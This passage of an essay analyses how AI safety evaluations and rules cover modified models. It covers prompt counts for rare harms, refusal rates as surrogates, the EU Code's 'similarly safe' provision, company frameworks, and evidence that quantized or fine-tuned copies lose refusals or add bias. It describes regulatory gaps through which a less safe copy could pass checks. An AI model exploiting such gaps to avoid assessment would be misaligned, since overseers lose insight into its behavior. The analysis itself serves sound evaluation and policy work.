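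The objection is right for common kinds of harmful request. A team that can measure perplexity can usually measure refusals too, and should. But some harms are too rare for an ordinary refusal test to detect.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a test needs. If a model gives harmful replies to a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it gives none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a clean result to be strong evidence, that chance should be small, such as 5% or less:

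| True rate of harmful replies | Prompts needed | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful replies to such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If compression raised the rate of catastrophic replies from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the original and compressed models would both almost certainly pass.

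Comparing two versions takes even more prompts than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%, a team would need about 3,679 prompts for each version. That figure assumes each version gets different prompts. Using the same prompts for both could reduce it. Many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, which provide less information than independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

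Kaur doesn't conclude that safety tests are useless. A few hundred prompts can rule out a 1% rate of harmful replies, and skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list. Suppose a team of testers can get harmful replies from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If the team tries a model once and gets no harmful reply, that is as strong a sign of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts, assuming an unsafe model replies harmfully to 1 in 1,000 of those prompts and a safe one to 1 in 2,000. The 90% and 10% figures are invented. To estimate real ones, testers would have to try their methods on a model known to be unsafe, such as a copy whose refusals a developer has deliberately removed.

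### Refusal tests as surrogates

For rare harms, a refusal rate is itself a surrogate for what happens to people, because it measures only how a model responds to a list of prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of replies that passed or failed. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. The researchers also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

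They suggest at least weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Weighted by how often each kind appeared in a large set of real conversations, the model would be expected to answer about 1 self-harm request and 7 hate or toxicity requests per 100,000 queries. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts.

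Even a well-designed benchmark doesn't measure what people do with a model's answers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a randomized trial in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions. The models were right 95% of the time when they received complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients and to 64% in longer conversations. When real users made the final decision, it was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues argue that better benchmarks could have revealed the drop from 95% to 64%, but only a study of users could have revealed the drop from 64% to 34%. The trial measured accuracy rather than refusals, but the harm from a dangerous answer also depends on whether someone can use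 it.

Some harms also take time to develop. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) points out that evaluations often measure immediate success and ignore users' over-reliance and loss of skills. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives unhealthy relationships with chatbots as another example. Adding more prompts to a refusal test would not reveal these harms.

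This reply to the objection shows that developers can't avoid surrogates for rare and long-term harms, but not that perplexity is a good one. Suppose that across modifications, perplexity predicted refusals with an *R*² of 0.6, refusals predicted real harm with the same *R*², and perplexity had no other connection to harm. In a simple linear model, perplexity would then predict harm with an *R*² of only 0.36. A team that needs a surrogate for rare harms would do better to start with refusals.

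To learn how well refusals predict harm, developers would need to track what happens after release and link it to specific model versions. Weidinger and colleagues describe how this works for medicines. Reports to a US database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and health authorities then changed their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

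## When an earlier safety evaluation is allowed to cover a modified model

Under the EU's rules and the leading companies' own policies, a gain in capability is the most common trigger for a new safety assessment. A change that leaves a model equally capable but less likely to refuse is harder to catch under these rules, and the triggers described here don't mention compression.

### Two uses of a capability score

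A developer can use a capability score in two different arguments for safety. The first is that the model is too weak to do a certain kind of harm. If it can't solve even simple hacking problems, it can't help much with a serious cyberattack, whether or not it refuses. The second is that a modified model still behaves safely because its score hasn't changed, as the team with the 4-bit copy argues.

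The studies of fine-tuned and compressed models weaken the second argument but provide little evidence about the first. A model doesn't gain the knowledge to carry out harmful requests just because it stops refusing them, and rounding its weights is unlikely to teach it a new skill. Fine-tuning could teach it one, so a fine-tuned model needs to be tested again for the dangerous skill itself.

The first argument no longer holds once a model is capable enough to do harm, because safety then depends on refusals and other safeguards. Suppose a model solves 60% of the hacking tasks it attempts and refuses 98% of malicious requests, so it gives working help with 1.2% of them. A compressed copy that solves only 50% of the tasks but refuses only 80% of the requests gives working help with 10%, about eight times the original's rate, even though it is less capable.

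### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. They can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

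A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model, but it can skip some of the work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. To serve as the reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
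2. The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, behavior and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with a company's own models.
3. The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
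3. The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), safeguards or other characteristics that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The Code requires the benchmarks to be at least state of the art but doesn't name any. It also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error but doesn't give a number, so each signatory has to choose its own equivalence margin.

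The benchmark condition makes sense only for tests on which a higher score means more danger. If a signatory applied it to a refusal test, a copy whose refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 40% would pass. The condition works well if the reference model was acceptable because it was too weak to do harm, but if the reference was acceptable because it refused harmful requests, an equal capability score doesn't show that the new model is as safe.

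The last condition covers behavior, but a signatory that never tests a copy's refusals may not know of any difference from the original. A regulator could argue that published failures, such as those Kadadekar found in AWQ and GPTQ copies, are reasonable grounds to suspect one. The wording allows both readings.

Even the first use requires some care with refusals. If a model declines to answer questions about dangerous skills, its low score doesn't show that it lacks them. Samwald and colleagues therefore want evaluation teams to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the resources to find and fix refusals that lower capability estimates.

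A company whose model has "similarly safe" status doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterward, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the status applies to every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. It still has to run the benchmarks and justify the status to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its own status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. Accelerated drug approval, by contrast, adds follow-up work, because a company that relies on a surrogate must run a confirmatory trial.

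*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the provision with Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has less work to do on them. The same reasoning could cover a compressed copy, because the Code compares individual model versions.

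A separate provision comes closer to requiring a check on behavior. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include a material change in propensities after further training. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed version. The provision would cover a modified copy that no longer refused harmful requests, but only if the signatory had noticed the change.

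### Changes made by someone else

These duties fall on the original provider, but many modified copies come from other people. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), a model that its original provider changes after the main training run, including by fine-tuning, counts as the same model, so the provider's existing duties continue. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then their duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that threshold (*General FAQ*).

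The threshold is very high. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text a model processes, so a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross the threshold after about 5 trillion more. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would use less than a millionth of the original compute, and quantization usually involves no further training.

This rule uses no capability score, and compute is a poor guide to how much a modification weakens a model's refusals. In Qi's experiments, brief training on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less safe. A company that downloads an open model and publishes a 4-bit copy would not become its provider under this rule, even if the copy refused no requests. The Commission wants to avoid burdening every small modification, and a company can calculate compute before it starts work.

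### What prompts a new assessment at the companies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first release to outside users. Later versions need another assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. To decide, it compares the versions' origin, size, input types and scores on general capability benchmarks after each round of further training. It may also run quick tests of the dangerous skills.

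A model below all the levels counts as acceptable because it should lack the skills to contribute much to severe harm. However, a general benchmark is only an indirect measure of a specific dangerous skill. Fine-tuning on virology might barely change an average over many subjects, so the quick tests matter more than the average. For models that have reached a level, Google DeepMind also assesses how well its safeguards work. A later version that refused less but was no more capable would not trigger a new capability assessment, though the company could still recheck the safeguards.

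Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models. The report includes tests of the models' behavior as well as their capabilities. Between reports, Anthropic analyzes a newly released model if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analyzed publicly. An equally capable model with weaker refusals might have to wait for the next report, although Anthropic also publishes a separate document, called a system card, with each new model.

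OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also organizes risks by capability and focuses on safeguards for models more capable than the company's existing ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU Code.

| Rule | What prompts new work | Use of a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, "similarly safe" models | A higher score than the reference model's, or a known difference that raises risk | Limits how much harm the model could do |
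| EU Code, report updates | A material change in capabilities, behavior or use | None required |
| EU guidelines for outside modifiers | More than a third of the original training compute | None |
| Google DeepMind, later versions | A capability gain that could undermine the safety case | Limits how much harm the model could do |
| Anthropic, risk reports | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Decides whether a model needs analysis between reports |

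If a rule requires new work only after a capability gain, a developer that does no more than the rule requires relies on the assumption that an unchanged capability score proves unchanged behavior, even though none of these rules states it.

The companies don't depend on refusals alone, which partly addresses the problem. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include *classifier guards*, which screen for dangerous content. Compressing the main model doesn't change a separate classifier. But someone who downloads an open model and runs a compressed copy at home may have no such filter.

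These frameworks also focus on catastrophic harm. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and research on social effects, and Google DeepMind through its wider responsibility practices. The rules described here mostly don't cover ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that stereotypes its users.

### Ferrara's case for testing the shipped copy

Emilio Ferrara, the computer scientist who ran the *QuantiBias* study, argues that developers should test the copy of a model that people use. The main evidence in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) is a gap between short safety tests and longer answers. Compressed models passed the short tests but produced stereotypes unprompted when they answered open-ended questions in eight languages. In one prompt, a landlord described late-paying tenants who included college students and middle-aged people, and did not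 ask for a generalization about either group.

These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B, with the average number of bits each copy really used per weight:

| Measurement | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotyped answers, independent judge | – | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
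| Stereotyped answers, judge from the Qwen family | – | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Refusals stayed steady even in the smallest copy, which lost seven points on MMLU-Redux. This is encouraging evidence from a model larger than most in the refusal audits. But steady refusals did not mean the model's longer answers were free of bias.

The results don't establish that compression caused the bias. *QuantiBias* gives no rate of stereotyped answers for the uncompressed model, which may have been just as biased. As compression increased, the rate changed little under the independent judge and rose under the Qwen judge. The Qwen result is less trustworthy because, in a smaller comparison, that judge's labels were uncorrelated with those of two independent judges. Better evidence of an effect comes from a second benchmark, where the independent judge labeled answers biased in 13.5% of cases at 5.2 bits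 and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. The Qwen judge's labels also showed a large increase on that benchmark.

Based on this work, Ferrara recommends that developers retest compressed copies for bias in open-ended answers, that evaluators record the precision and configuration of the copy they tested, and that certification tests include long answers in several languages. The evidence for longer and more varied tests is strong, but a developer could run those on the original model. The case for testing each copy depends more on the second benchmark and on Kadadekar's copies that stopped refusing.

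Recording the configuration is a sensible request because labels can mislead. In the study, labels overstated compression by 11% to 40%. The copy labeled 4-bit, for example, used 5.2 bits per weight, and the one labeled 2-bit used 2.8. Ferrara's article incorrectly states that labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14, which is roughly how many times smaller the copies were than the original.

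Ferrara also warns against requiring one particular fix. Having the model reason before answering roughly halved Qwen's rate of stereotyped answers, according to the Qwen judge's labels, but made almost no difference in Gemma.

### The cost of testing every variant

Developers can argue that they release too many variants to assess each one fully. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. In its own reports, it expects to analyze similar models together and justify the grouping. Under the EU Code, companies likewise don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

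The objection is strong for full assessments. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a serious risk. A developer with three models in six formats each would have 18 copies to assess. At 20 days each, one team assessing them one at a time would need 360 business days for each risk.

The objection is much weaker against a basic refusal test. With 500 prompts per copy, the same developer would need 9,000 short replies and a judge model to label them. It could run this test on every copy and save the full assessment for copies whose results had changed. The Code already separates lighter, automated evaluations from full assessments, so this arrangement would fit.

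Grouping also requires evidence that the members of a group behave alike, such as a record of past changes like the one Schultzberg's shipping rule is based on. Kadadekar's GGUF copies at 4 bits or more may be such a group.

Neither grouping nor a refusal test helps with copies that the original developer never sees. Anyone can compress an open model and upload the result, usually without taking on a provider's duties. If the developer records which version it tested, as Ferrara recommends, people who download such a copy can at least tell that the published safety results came from a different version.
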